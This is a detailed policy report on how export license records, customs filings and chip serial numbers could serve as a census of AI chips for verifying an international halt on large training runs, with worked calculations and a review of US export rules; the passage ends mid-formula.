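# Export license records and chip serial numbers as ways to count AI compute

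## AI chips, export licenses and the idea of a halt census

A government could use export license records and chip serial numbers to count the processors that train AI. A license record covers a transaction, listing the companies involved and the quantity, while a serial number identifies a single chip. This difference matters most for a halt census, which is a count of AI chips, including their locations and groupings, that would let officials stop large-scale AI training and check that it has stopped.

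The record of a license that lets a company receive 10,000 chips gives that number, the company's name and an address. A serial-level inventory of the same chips would have 10,000 entries, each pairing a chip's serial number with the rack that holds it. An inspector could check a rack against the inventory and notice if one chip were missing, but couldn't do this with the license record because it doesn't show which chips belong in the rack.

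By August 2026, the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026), which relied on the Financial Times. Three months later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that US officials had approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China out of 3.4 million requested. Tencent and its subsidiaries accounted for 150,000 of the approved chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That is fifteen times Tencent's reported delivery, and neither figure shows where the chips are.

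### From a chip to a cluster

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training a neural network. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is the usual standard for comparing AI chips. The H200 is the same processor with more and faster memory, and AMD's MI325X competes with the H200.

"Chip" can mean either a die or a package. A die is a rectangle of silicon cut from a larger wafer. A packaging company mounts one or more dies on a base, together with stacks of memory, to make a single component called a package. The H100 package has one computing die, Nvidia's later B200 has two, and the MI325X has eight. A census of dies would count an MI325X as eight times an H100, regardless of how much work each can do. In 2025 Nvidia announced a future rack as NVL144, counting dies, and in 2026 it presented the same rack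 as NVL72, counting packages. The package is the sensible unit, so "chip" means package from here on.

Chips reach a data center inside larger equipment. A module is a small circuit board that carries one or more chips and plugs into a server. The H100 module for large servers holds one chip, while Nvidia's GB200 module holds two AI chips and an ordinary processor to direct them. A server is a complete computer, and the standard H100 or H200 server holds eight chips. Servers sit in a rack, a cabinet that supplies power, cooling and cabling. A rack commonly holds four eight-chip servers, though the building's power supply often determines the number. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one training run, and it may fill one rack or several halls.

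At these ratios, the 10,000 H200s in the opening case would fill 1,250 servers and about 313 racks. The same number of chips would fill 139 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A quantity without a unit is therefore ambiguous, since "1,250" could mean 1,250 chips or 1,250 servers containing 10,000 chips.

### Export licenses and the companies they name

An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licenses for AI chips. BIS (2026) describes its mission as maintaining an effective system of export control and treaty compliance to serve national security, foreign policy and economic aims.

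US export rules sort goods by control number. The first digit gives the field: 3 for electronics, 4 for computers, 5 for telecommunications and information security. AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers or circuit assemblies that contain them fall under 4A090. A rule in the Federal Register (2023) divided 3A090 into paragraph .a, for the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b, for a band below them. The same rule added ".z" paragraphs to nine control numbers to cover products in other classes that reach the same performance. For example, a server with encryption functions may fall under 5A002.z. A search of license records for 3A090 alone would find loose chips but miss many finished servers.

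Whether a shipment needs a license depends on where it goes and on who owns the recipient. The present rule is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. (It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules had "AI", because an executive order changed the official wording.) According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license to ship to three groups of countries. One group, D:5, is made up of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Exporters also need a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, the movement of chips to users or places that no license authorized. Companies with US headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports.

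BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or with a parent there, needs licensed chips wherever it operates, even where the destination alone would not require a license. The November rule also covers chips bound for any data center that the exporter knows will supply such companies with large amounts of computing power remotely.

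Chips that require an export license can still be exported if the license is approved. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China and Macau, and the approvals for Tencent fall under that program. License records omit the many exports to other countries that need no license, as well as domestic US sales and chips made outside US control.

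BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the regulations that covers applications, defines the parties. The applicant is the exporter, the US company with authority over sending the goods out of the country. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad that receives them. The end user is the party abroad that "receives and ultimately uses" them. Banks and freight agents may handle the goods on the way, but as intermediate consignees they cannot be the ultimate consignee or the end user. Often one company is both ultimate consignee and end user. The two are different companies when, for example, a group's purchasing company takes delivery of 10,000 chips and hands them to a sister company that runs the data center.

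If an AI developer rents the whole data center for three months to train a model, it never receives a chip, so under these definitions it is neither consignee nor end user. But a halt would have to stop that training run. The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap by requiring exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, but only customers with ties to D:5 countries or Macau.

The quantity on an export license limits future trade and does not count the chips that exist in a given place. One license may cover many shipments, and Part 748 lets the applicant enter "a reasonable estimate of items to be shipped" over the life of the license. The approved quantity can therefore differ widely from the number of chips in a country. Inquisitr noted that on 11 May 2026 the records still listed the chips approved for China as "approved, not shipped".

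### TPP and the H100-equivalent

Chips differ in power, so a census needs a way to add them up. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Most AI training uses 16-bit or shorter numbers. Nvidia rates the H100, in its version for large servers, at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and so

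989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Multiplying by bit length keeps a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting the speed in a different number format. With 8-bit numbers the H100 does twice as many operations, about 1,979 trillion a second, and 1,979 × 8 again gives about 15,800. If the formats give different products, the highest one counts. Data sheets sometimes list double these speeds by assuming that the chip can skip zeros in the data, but the rules disregard that doubling. A chip falls under 3A090.a at a TPP of 4,800 or more, or at a lower TPP if it achieves that performance on a small area of silicon.

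H100-equivalents express computing power as the number of H100s that would supply it. Dividing TPP by 15,800 gives the number of H100-equivalents. The table shows this conversion for five chips, based on their makers' peak 16-bit rates.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | about 5,000 | 0.3 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 1 |
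| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 1 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | about 36,000 | 2.3 |

TPP is a crude measure, but anyone with a data sheet can compute it. The H200 and H100 have the same TPP, although the H200's larger and faster memory makes it better at many tasks. TPP also doesn't measure how well chips work together, which matters a great deal in training.

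TPP can also be added up across chips. License applicants must state the total TPP for each item they want to export, according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile, and 10,000 H100s come to about 158 million. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above 12 million, or about 760 H100s in 95 servers, and Morrison Foerster note that this total may be spread over linked data centers. The number of chips cannot be worked out from the total alone, because 158 million could mean 10,000 H100s or about 7,600 MI325Xs. A census that recorded only computing power would therefore not show how many chips to look for.

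### What a halt would stop

Training sets a model's internal numbers, its weights, by running enormous amounts of data through it. Using the finished model is called inference, and each task needs far less computing power than training. A halt to frontier training would forbid new training runs above some size but let people go on using existing models. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations in total and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The researchers concede that the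 political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

A limit on operations implies a limit on chips, because a run's total operations equal the number of chips times their speed times the duration. If H100s achieve half their peak 16-bit rate, 10,000 of them reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, while 16 would need four years. This partly explains why Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. The cap is less restrictive for the lower threshold of 10²² operations, which 16 H100s would pass in about fifteen days.

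Chips also suit this purpose better than algorithms and data, which can be copied at almost no cost. AI chips are physical and expensive. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which makes 10,000 of them worth roughly $300 million. Few companies can make these chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. A chip count therefore gives an upper limit on how much training anyone could be doing, even when outsiders can't see what the chips are being used for.

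That ceiling becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, two chips could do what sixteen do now, and a census that ignored small sets would miss them. They propose restricting research on algorithms as well, which is probably the most contentious part of the plan. Without some such measure, counting chips can delay AI development but not hold it back indefinitely.

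Scher and colleagues argue that a halt requires a census of existing chips as well as tracking of new ones, even if new production soon swamps the existing stock. Their reasoning seems right. The danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so 10,000 untracked H100s would be enough for a forbidden run however many newer chips are under inspection. They do not trust voluntary declarations, because the US and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Their plan combines supply-chain records, including export licenses, with mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. The aim is to get inspectors physically to the chips, since with current technology nobody can verify what a chip is doing without first knowing where it is.

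## What a halt census has to record

Officials could record a chip's address and other details about it, and which of these matter depends on what people would have to do during a halt. Someone would have to order operators to stop training, confirm that they did, and then keep the idle chips out of new clusters and look for undeclared chips. The order requires little more than a list of operators' names, but the other tasks require much more information.

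### What each task needs

A stop order has to go to a company that can switch the chips off, which is the owner or whoever runs the building, and often not the AI developer. The same chips can also be leased twice. Microsoft, for example, rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again to its own customers, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research institute Epoch AI with estimates of how much AI computing power exists and who holds it. So a census should record both the owner and the operator of each site. Exact chip counts hardly matter at this stage, because an order binds a company with 900,000 chips just as it binds one with a million. Totals by owner mainly help officials decide whom to call first.

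To confirm the halt, inspectors need a list of sites and a chip count for each. Suppose a company reports 10,000 idle H200s at one address, and inspectors find 1,125 idle servers there, which hold 9,000 chips. They would know to ask about the other 1,000, which they would have had no reason to do if the company had reported only an address. Inspectors would also need serial numbers unless they could count every site on the same day. The visits would probably take weeks, and a company that had hidden 1,000 chips could fill the gap by trucking in 1,000 from a hall that inspectors had already visited. Serial numbers would reveal this because the same chips would be recorded at both sites.

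A company can regroup its chips without changing any total. It might own 1,600 H100s, sixteen in each of a hundred offices, and move them all into one hall. The sixteen chips in one office would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the point at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. All 1,600 working together in the hall would take 18 days. To notice the change, officials need to know which chips form a cluster and how fast the links between them are.

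Undeclared chips are harder to count because officials need a second source, such as manufacturers' production and sales records. They could subtract the declared total from the manufactured total, but a small percentage error in either would amount to many chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025. A 1 percent error in either total would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

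Matching the two lists chip by chip works better. Every serial number that a manufacturer issued but nobody declared is a lead, usually with a last known buyer. A list of individual chips also lets officials who find a chip in a warehouse check whether anyone declared it.

### How many chips can go missing

The time that a training run takes follows from a short formula:

T = C / (N × p × u)

T is the time in seconds, C the number of operations in the run, N the number of chips and p the peak speed of each. The last term, u, is utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. For 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization and a run of 10²⁴ operations,

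T = 10²⁴ / (1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The next table varies the number of chips and the limit. Besides the limits of 10²² and 10²⁴, Scher and colleagues propose one of 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them, but a government can still prevent large modifications. The column for 10²⁶ shows a much looser limit for comparison.

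| H100s | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Turning the formula around gives the number of chips that a hidden run needs:

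N = C / (T × p × u)

Here T is how long the run has before somebody notices. Scher and colleagues propose that countries update their registers every 90 days. If serious checks are also 90 days apart, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 325 H100s. It would need nearly 1,000 with monthly checks and only 80 with yearly ones. The number of chips is proportional to the limit, so with 90-day checks, a limit of 10²³ corresponds to about 33 chips and a limit of 10²⁶ to about 32,500.

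A set of 325 chips would fit in 41 eight-chip servers, and is equivalent to roughly two of Nvidia's 72-chip racks if the racks hold B200s. It makes up about one in every 60,000 chips in the world's stock. If a census missed 1 percent of that stock and one party held all the missing chips, that party could perform 10²⁴ operations in three and a half hours.

The tolerance of 325 chips applies to the chips that any one party could pool. Clerical errors scattered among a thousand honest owners do not add up to a cluster, so a census can be wrong by far more than 325 chips overall and still serve its purpose. But the tolerance has to cover all of a party's sites together, because a company that hid 325 chips at each of a hundred sites would have 32,500, enough to finish the run in under a day.

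Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together over long-distance links. A single site of 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to reach a limit of 10²⁶, so it looks harmless by itself. Twenty such sites working together would need a month if they lost no efficiency, though in practice they would lose some. Linking sites matters little under a limit of 10²⁴, which one site could reach alone in six days.

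A violator could get more computation from each chip than the tolerance of 325 chips assumes. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 performs twice as many operations a second, and Scher and colleagues count each of these as a full operation. They also assume 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Together these changes make the chips 2.5 times as fast and reduce the tolerance to 130. Scher and colleagues also cite a threefold yearly improvement in training methods. If the limit were lowered to match, the original tolerance of 325 would fall to about 36 within two years.

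### The fields and their tolerances

The table below lists the fields a halt census needs. The tolerance of 325 is based on a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a check every 90 days and 40 percent utilization. The other tolerances are judgments.

| Data field | Task it serves | Error the task can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and operator of each site | Ordering a stop | No missing operator of a large site |
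| Total chips by owner | Deciding whom to contact first | Tens of percent |
| Site address | Confirming the stop | No missing sites that together hold 325 H100-equivalents for one party |
| Chip model and count at each site | Confirming the stop | 325 H100-equivalents over all of one party's sites |
| Status of each chip: running, off, broken or destroyed | Confirming the stop | The same 325, because owners can repair broken chips |
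| Grouping of chips into clusters | Preventing regrouping | A few hundred chips in a large cluster, almost none near a legal size limit |
| Interconnect speed | Preventing regrouping | Large, if officials can still tell fast links from slow ones |
| Identifier of each chip | Preventing regrouping and noticing undeclared chips | A few hundred unmatched numbers for each party |
| Total manufactured, by model | Noticing undeclared chips | About 325 if officials only subtract totals, more if they match identifiers |

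The census should record the chip model as well as the count because people convert chips to H100-equivalents in different ways. Scher and colleagues use TPP, while Epoch AI compares speeds with 8-bit numbers. The two methods agree for most Nvidia chips, but a chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits and ran no faster at 8 bits would count as one H100 by TPP and half of one by Epoch AI's method. If the census gives both the model and the number of chips, anyone can redo the conversion.

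Overcounting also creates a risk. A company that declares 10,000 chips but has only 9,500 could later bring in 500 undeclared chips without changing its total. Only a list of identifiers would show that the added chips were not among those it had declared.

The entries also go out of date quickly. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that pace, a fifth of all the AI computing power ever sold would have been sold in the last three months. A census that was perfect when officials finished it could be missing a fifth of the stock by the next quarterly update, unless they also recorded new chips as they left the factory.

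### What the draft agreement requires

Scher and colleagues would have each country declare its "covered chip clusters". A set of chips qualifies if it exceeds 16 H100s in computing power or memory and meets one of three conditions: the chips share a location, the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or the chips work on a task together. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than that, so hobbyists should not exceed the speed limit by accident.

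The memory test covers sets of chips that a count of computing power would miss. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is within the limit. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so ten of them exceed it. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one room are therefore exempt, but two eight-chip H200 servers are not. Scher and colleagues added the memory test to make it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small sets.

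The cap of 16 is a compromise, because a lower cap would stop more but small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that authorities could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and "serial or other unique identifiers where available". These match most of the fields in the table above. The words "where available" are a weakness because a country could submit only counts and say it had no identifiers.

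Arms control offers a precedent for listing individual items. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite, named the warships to be scrapped. But it dealt with dozens of ships, and a chip register would have millions of entries.

Other rules would keep the register accurate between its 90-day updates. Countries would announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, wait for approval and let inspectors watch. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until inspectors certified their destruction. Owners of smaller, exempt sets of chips would not be allowed to combine them or rotate them among sites to evade monitoring.

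Under consolidation, data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are, in private hands, once they had cameras and other security equipment. Clusters below 1,000 would move into a manageable number of shared facilities, and their owners could still use them remotely. At declared sites, inspectors would continuously check how the chips were being used. If they could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would have to keep checking that they stayed off.

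An appendix gives a timetable for finding the clusters. Authorities would register those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest in the second year. These dates closely follow the training-time formula. On Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ operations in 11.7 days, 100 in 117 days and 16 in two years, so authorities would find most clusters shortly before those clusters could complete a forbidden run. But authorities would have to order the largest sites to power down before counting them, because 100,000 H100s could complete such a run in less than three hours.

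The appendix's timetable conflicts with the main text of the agreement, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster, including those just above 16 H100-equivalents. The appendix is probably more realistic, because Scher and colleagues expect small clusters to be hard to find. If so, the first registers would be missing some small clusters for more than a year.

### Declaring chips and accounting for their time

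Scher and Thiergart start from a simpler procedure in which countries declare their chips, inspectors visit data centers to count the chips, and cameras then monitor whether any leave. They suggest both tracking chips and searching for secret data centers, but expect tracking to be more reliable. Secret data centers may be hard to detect, and several small ones can work as one, whereas few companies make the chips and outsiders can monitor the supply chain.

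They also describe a registry of activity, which they call "compute accounting". A data center records what its chips did, and a verifier tests the records, for example by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. On the assumptions used above, 10²⁴ operations take about 700,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so its operator would have to account for about 97 percent of them.

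Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this is difficult to show for most ways of classifying what chips do. It also depends on an accurate chip count. If the site declared 10,000 chips but had 10,325, the operator could account for every hour of the declared chips and still have 700,000 chip-hours left over. An activity registry therefore cannot replace a chip count, although it can make a long gap between inspections less dangerous.

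### Would totals by owner be enough?

A much simpler census might be enough if the main task were to give the order to halt. Governments address orders to companies, and companies know where their own chips are. If a few companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, a government could send the order to those few, and each could pass it on to its sites. Nobody would have to collect serial numbers or the location of every cluster, which companies and armed forces would rather keep secret. License records already name companies and quantities, so on this view they would be close to a usable census for the chips they cover.

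Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

Chip owners are also better recipients for halt orders than AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI brings the total to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30 percent of the world's stock. These estimates are very uncertain, especially for DeepMind and Meta. Still, orders to these five developers would leave most of the world's chips available to others, while orders to the five largest owners would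 cover 71 percent.

The other 29 percent is about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly 18,000 times what a hidden run needs under a limit of 10²⁴. Some of it belongs to well-known companies such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures does not fully break down the owners it groups as "Other". Because ownership is concentrated, the first few letters would cover much of the compute, but officials would still have to find the many smaller owners.

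Public totals of AI chips are rough even for the big companies, because Epoch AI infers them from Nvidia's revenue, analysts' reports and capital spending. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation in 2024, but Meta had said that January that it planned to buy 340,000. For the chips Google designs itself, Epoch AI gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. A government could remove most of this uncertainty by requiring companies to report exact numbers.

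An exact total alone gives inspectors nothing to check. Suppose Google reported 5 million H100-equivalents, all of them idle. An inspector at one of its data centers would not know how many to expect in the building. The company could leave out a whole site, and visits to the others would not reveal the omission. Inspectors can test a total only after someone has broken it down into a count for each site, which is most of the work of a census.

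Outside observers can supply only part of this information. Epoch AI maps 99 large AI data centers using satellite images, building permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the map, these sites held an estimated 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 percent. Its estimate of the power available to a site's computers is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The largest site on the map, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so an error by a factor of 1.4 there would amount to more than 400,000 H100-equivalents.

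Sites that draw less than 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing from the map, but they can still be large enough to matter for a halt. A 100-megawatt site with as much computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2 would have about 118,000 H100-equivalents and could perform 10²⁴ operations in six hours.

Totals by owner are therefore enough to start a halt but not to verify one. A government that stopped its own companies for a few weeks might accept such totals, since executives who lied would risk prosecution. A halt between the United States and China would lack that safeguard, because neither government could prosecute the other's executives.

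## What an export license record contains

License records are most like a census in that they give totals for named companies. A hypothetical sale shows how reliable those totals are and what else the records contain. Suppose a US server maker has sold 1,250 H200 servers, containing 10,000 chips in total, to a Malaysian cloud group. The group's purchasing company in Kuala Lumpur will take delivery, and a sister company will run the servers in a data center in Johor, about 300 kilometers away. The sale needs a US license because Malaysia is one of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026.

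### The application

The server maker applies through BIS's online filing system, or on a paper form called BIS-748P if BIS allows it. Either way, it fills in numbered blocks, and the table shows the main ones with entries for the imaginary sale.

| Block | Content | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Applicant | The US server maker |
| 16 | Purchaser | The purchasing company, Kuala Lumpur |
| 17 | Intermediate consignee | A freight agent |
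| 18 | Ultimate consignee | The purchasing company, Kuala Lumpur |
| 19 | End user | The sister company, at its office address |
| 21 | Specific end use | Cloud computing for business customers |
| 22(a) | Control number | 4A090 |
| 22(c) | Model number | The server maker's own model number |
| 22(e) and (f) | Quantity and unit | 1,250, by number |
| 22(g) and (h) | Unit price and total price | $250,000 and $312.5 million |
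| 22(j) | Technical description | Server with eight Nvidia H200 chips |
| 24 | Additional information | Anything that does not fit elsewhere |

The application form has no block for serial numbers, probably mainly because exporters apply months ahead, often before the factory has built the goods, so the serial numbers may not exist yet. BIS does not accept applications for shipments already aboard a ship or plane. A list of serial numbers would fit better in a document that the exporter files when the goods leave.

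The form also has no block for where the servers will run. The applicant must give the name and address of every party, but a company's address may be its head office. In the imaginary sale, both foreign addresses could be in Kuala Lumpur while all 10,000 chips go to Johor. The description of the end use might mention the data center, and BIS can ask for more information than the form requires. An official looking for the building would then have to read free text, one application at a time.

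The chip count is easier to recover. The quantity of 1,250 refers to servers, and the model number is the server's, but the technical description should name the chip. Applicants must state the total TPP, which can be used to check the chip count. For this sale the total is about 158 million, or 126,400 per server. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each server must hold eight chips.

A sale to several end users is harder to break down by recipient. The applicant can list the additional end users on an appendix to the form. If the application names five companies but gives only a single total of 1,250 servers, officials know which companies may receive servers but not how many each will get.

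A supplement to Part 748 sets out the extra information required for some goods and transactions. Its 28 entries include digital computers, robots and transfers within a foreign country. BIS added the latest entry, for "AI commodities", in January 2026 as part of its new policy on chips for China.

For any computer that needs a license to be sold to mainland China, the exporter must also obtain a PRC End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. The exporter may apply for the license before it has the statement but cannot ship without it. These statements could be useful in a halt between the two countries, since each government would hold its own record of the same sale. Some servers may not have one, because BIS exempts encryption products under control number 5A002 from the requirement, and some AI servers fall under 5A002.z.

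An applicant must tell BIS promptly if the terms of the order or the facts of the transaction change materially, even after some of the goods have shipped. A new end user would be a material change, but a move from the hall in Johor to another hall of the same company might not be, because the application never had to name the hall.

### Why requests and approvals do not add up to a count

A total across applications can count the same chips more than once. An exporter can't file a second application for a transaction while the first is pending, but can submit a new one for the same goods if BIS denies the first or returns it without a decision. The 3.4 million chips that companies asked to send to China may include such repeats. Officials with access to the files could remove the duplicates because a new application has to cite the old one's control number, but this can't be done from the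 published totals alone.

Approvals can also overlap. BIS advises exporters to apply for the next license before the current one expires, so that shipments continue without a break. Suppose a company has a license for 10,000 chips, ships 7,000 and then receives a second license for another 10,000. The approvals add up to 20,000, but only 7,000 chips have left. If the first license then expires with 3,000 chips unshipped, at most 17,000 can ever leave under the two licenses.

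Outsiders seldom see these records because BIS keeps the information in applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the head of BIS approves its release. The figures for China became public only because a congressional committee chairman released them. A treaty body would need a standing arrangement to get the same data.

### The license

If BIS approves the sale, the license repeats much of the application. It lists the parties, items, quantity, value and expiry date. Licenses generally last four years, though BIS can allow longer for multiyear projects. All 1,250 servers could legally leave in the first week or the last. For a census that countries update every 90 days, an approval is therefore a poor guide to when chips will arrive.

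When a license counts items by number, the quantity is a firm upper limit, but the exporter may exceed the stated value by up to 25 percent if prices rise. A license for 1,250 servers worth $312.5 million therefore allows shipments worth about $391 million. Dividing that amount by the original price per server would give more than 1,560 servers. That is an overcount of about 310 servers, or about 2,500 chips, which is nearly eight times the number that could complete a forbidden run in 90 days.

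BIS can also attach conditions to a license. These commonly restrict resale and may require the exporter to keep records or report on deliveries. Conditions could help a census more than any other part of the license, because BIS could use them to require the exporter to report the serial number and installation address of every server once it is running. This would not require a new form, but it would cover only future licenses.

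### Quantities in equivalents

Some of the best-known figures for licensed chips measure computing power rather than the number of chips. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that earlier US licenses had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the United Arab Emirates, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. It also said that licenses from September 2025 allowed it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in the form of Nvidia's much newer GB300 systems.

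An H100 or H200 does about 3.2 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an A100. The 21,500 A100 equivalents could therefore be nearly 21,500 chips if almost all were A100s, or about 6,800 if almost all were the newer types. An inspector using Microsoft's figure in the Emirates would not know whether to expect 850 or 2,700 eight-chip servers.

The figure for the GB300s looks easier to convert, since it involves only one kind of chip, but the answer depends on the measure. Nvidia rates each chip in a GB300 at about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or eight times the A100's 312 trillion. That gives

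60,400 ÷ 8 ≈ 7,500 chips.

TPP is calculated with the number format that gives the highest product of operations per second and bit length, which for this chip is the 4-bit format. At 15,000 trillion operations a second, the chip's TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, about twelve times the A100's. With this TPP, the same calculation gives about 5,000 chips. The two estimates differ by 2,500 chips, enough to fill about 35 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and Microsoft's announcement does not show which estimate is closer to the actual count.

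BIS may still have the true number. The application form has blocks for model and quantity, so the files probably list actual systems, and Microsoft may have converted them to give the public a single figure. Equivalents are a reasonable way to limit how much computing power a country receives, but a census would have to use the files.

### The export filing

When goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight agent files a record in the Automated Export System (AES), which the Census Bureau and the customs service use to track exports. The record is due two hours before departure for air cargo and 24 hours before loading for sea cargo. If the server maker sends its 1,250 servers on five flights of 250, each flight has its own record, which lists the exporter, the ultimate consignee, the destination country, the date, the port, the carrier, the goods, their quantity, weight and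 value, and the license number.

The license number makes it possible to count shipments against the approved total:

servers left to ship = servers authorized − servers in all filings that cite the license.

After three flights, the filings add up to 750 servers, or 6,000 chips, and 500 servers remain. The filings are much better evidence than the license alone because they cover goods that an exporter has handed to a carrier, but they show only that the goods left. A server that comes back for repair and goes out again can also appear in two filings, in which case the total counts it twice.

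Other details are lost at this stage. AES has no field for the end user, so the filings for the imaginary sale would name the purchasing company in Kuala Lumpur and not the sister company that runs the data center. Officials can recover the name by looking up the license. The unit of quantity depends on the customs category of the goods, and a shipment of servers is recorded as a number of servers. Whoever compiles the census has to check the application for the number of chips in each server.

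AES does not require serial numbers for chips or servers, but it has a field for vehicle identification numbers, which exporters of used cars must fill in. The system can evidently handle one identifier per item. BIS and the Census Bureau would have to require serial numbers for AI servers, and exporters would have to submit 1,250 server numbers, or 10,000 chip numbers, where they now enter one quantity.

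Filings cover some chips that are exported without a license. Exporters generally have to file for any product worth more than $2,500, whether or not it needs a license, and a single AI chip costs many times that. Filings could therefore help count chips that go to countries where no license is required.

But AES records only goods that leave from the United States. This is a serious limitation for AI hardware, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and manufacturers there and in Mexico assemble many of the servers. US rules can still require a license for a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, because they also apply to foreign products made with US technology, but the shipment creates no AES record. BIS would then have to rely on reports from the exporter or on Taiwan's customs data to learn how much of the license the company had used.

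### The January 2026 rule for China

Under BIS's January rule, exporters who want to send H200-class chips to China must make several promises about supply, security and testing. The rule covers the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, as long as they were already on sale in the United States when it came out. According to its summary in the Federal Register, the exporter has to certify that:

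- the United States has a sufficient supply of the product
- making it for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for US users
- the recipient has shown that its security procedures are good enough
- an independent laboratory in the United States tests the product's performance.

The rule also limits volume. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. In symbols,

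S(China and Macau) ≤ 0.5 × S(United States),

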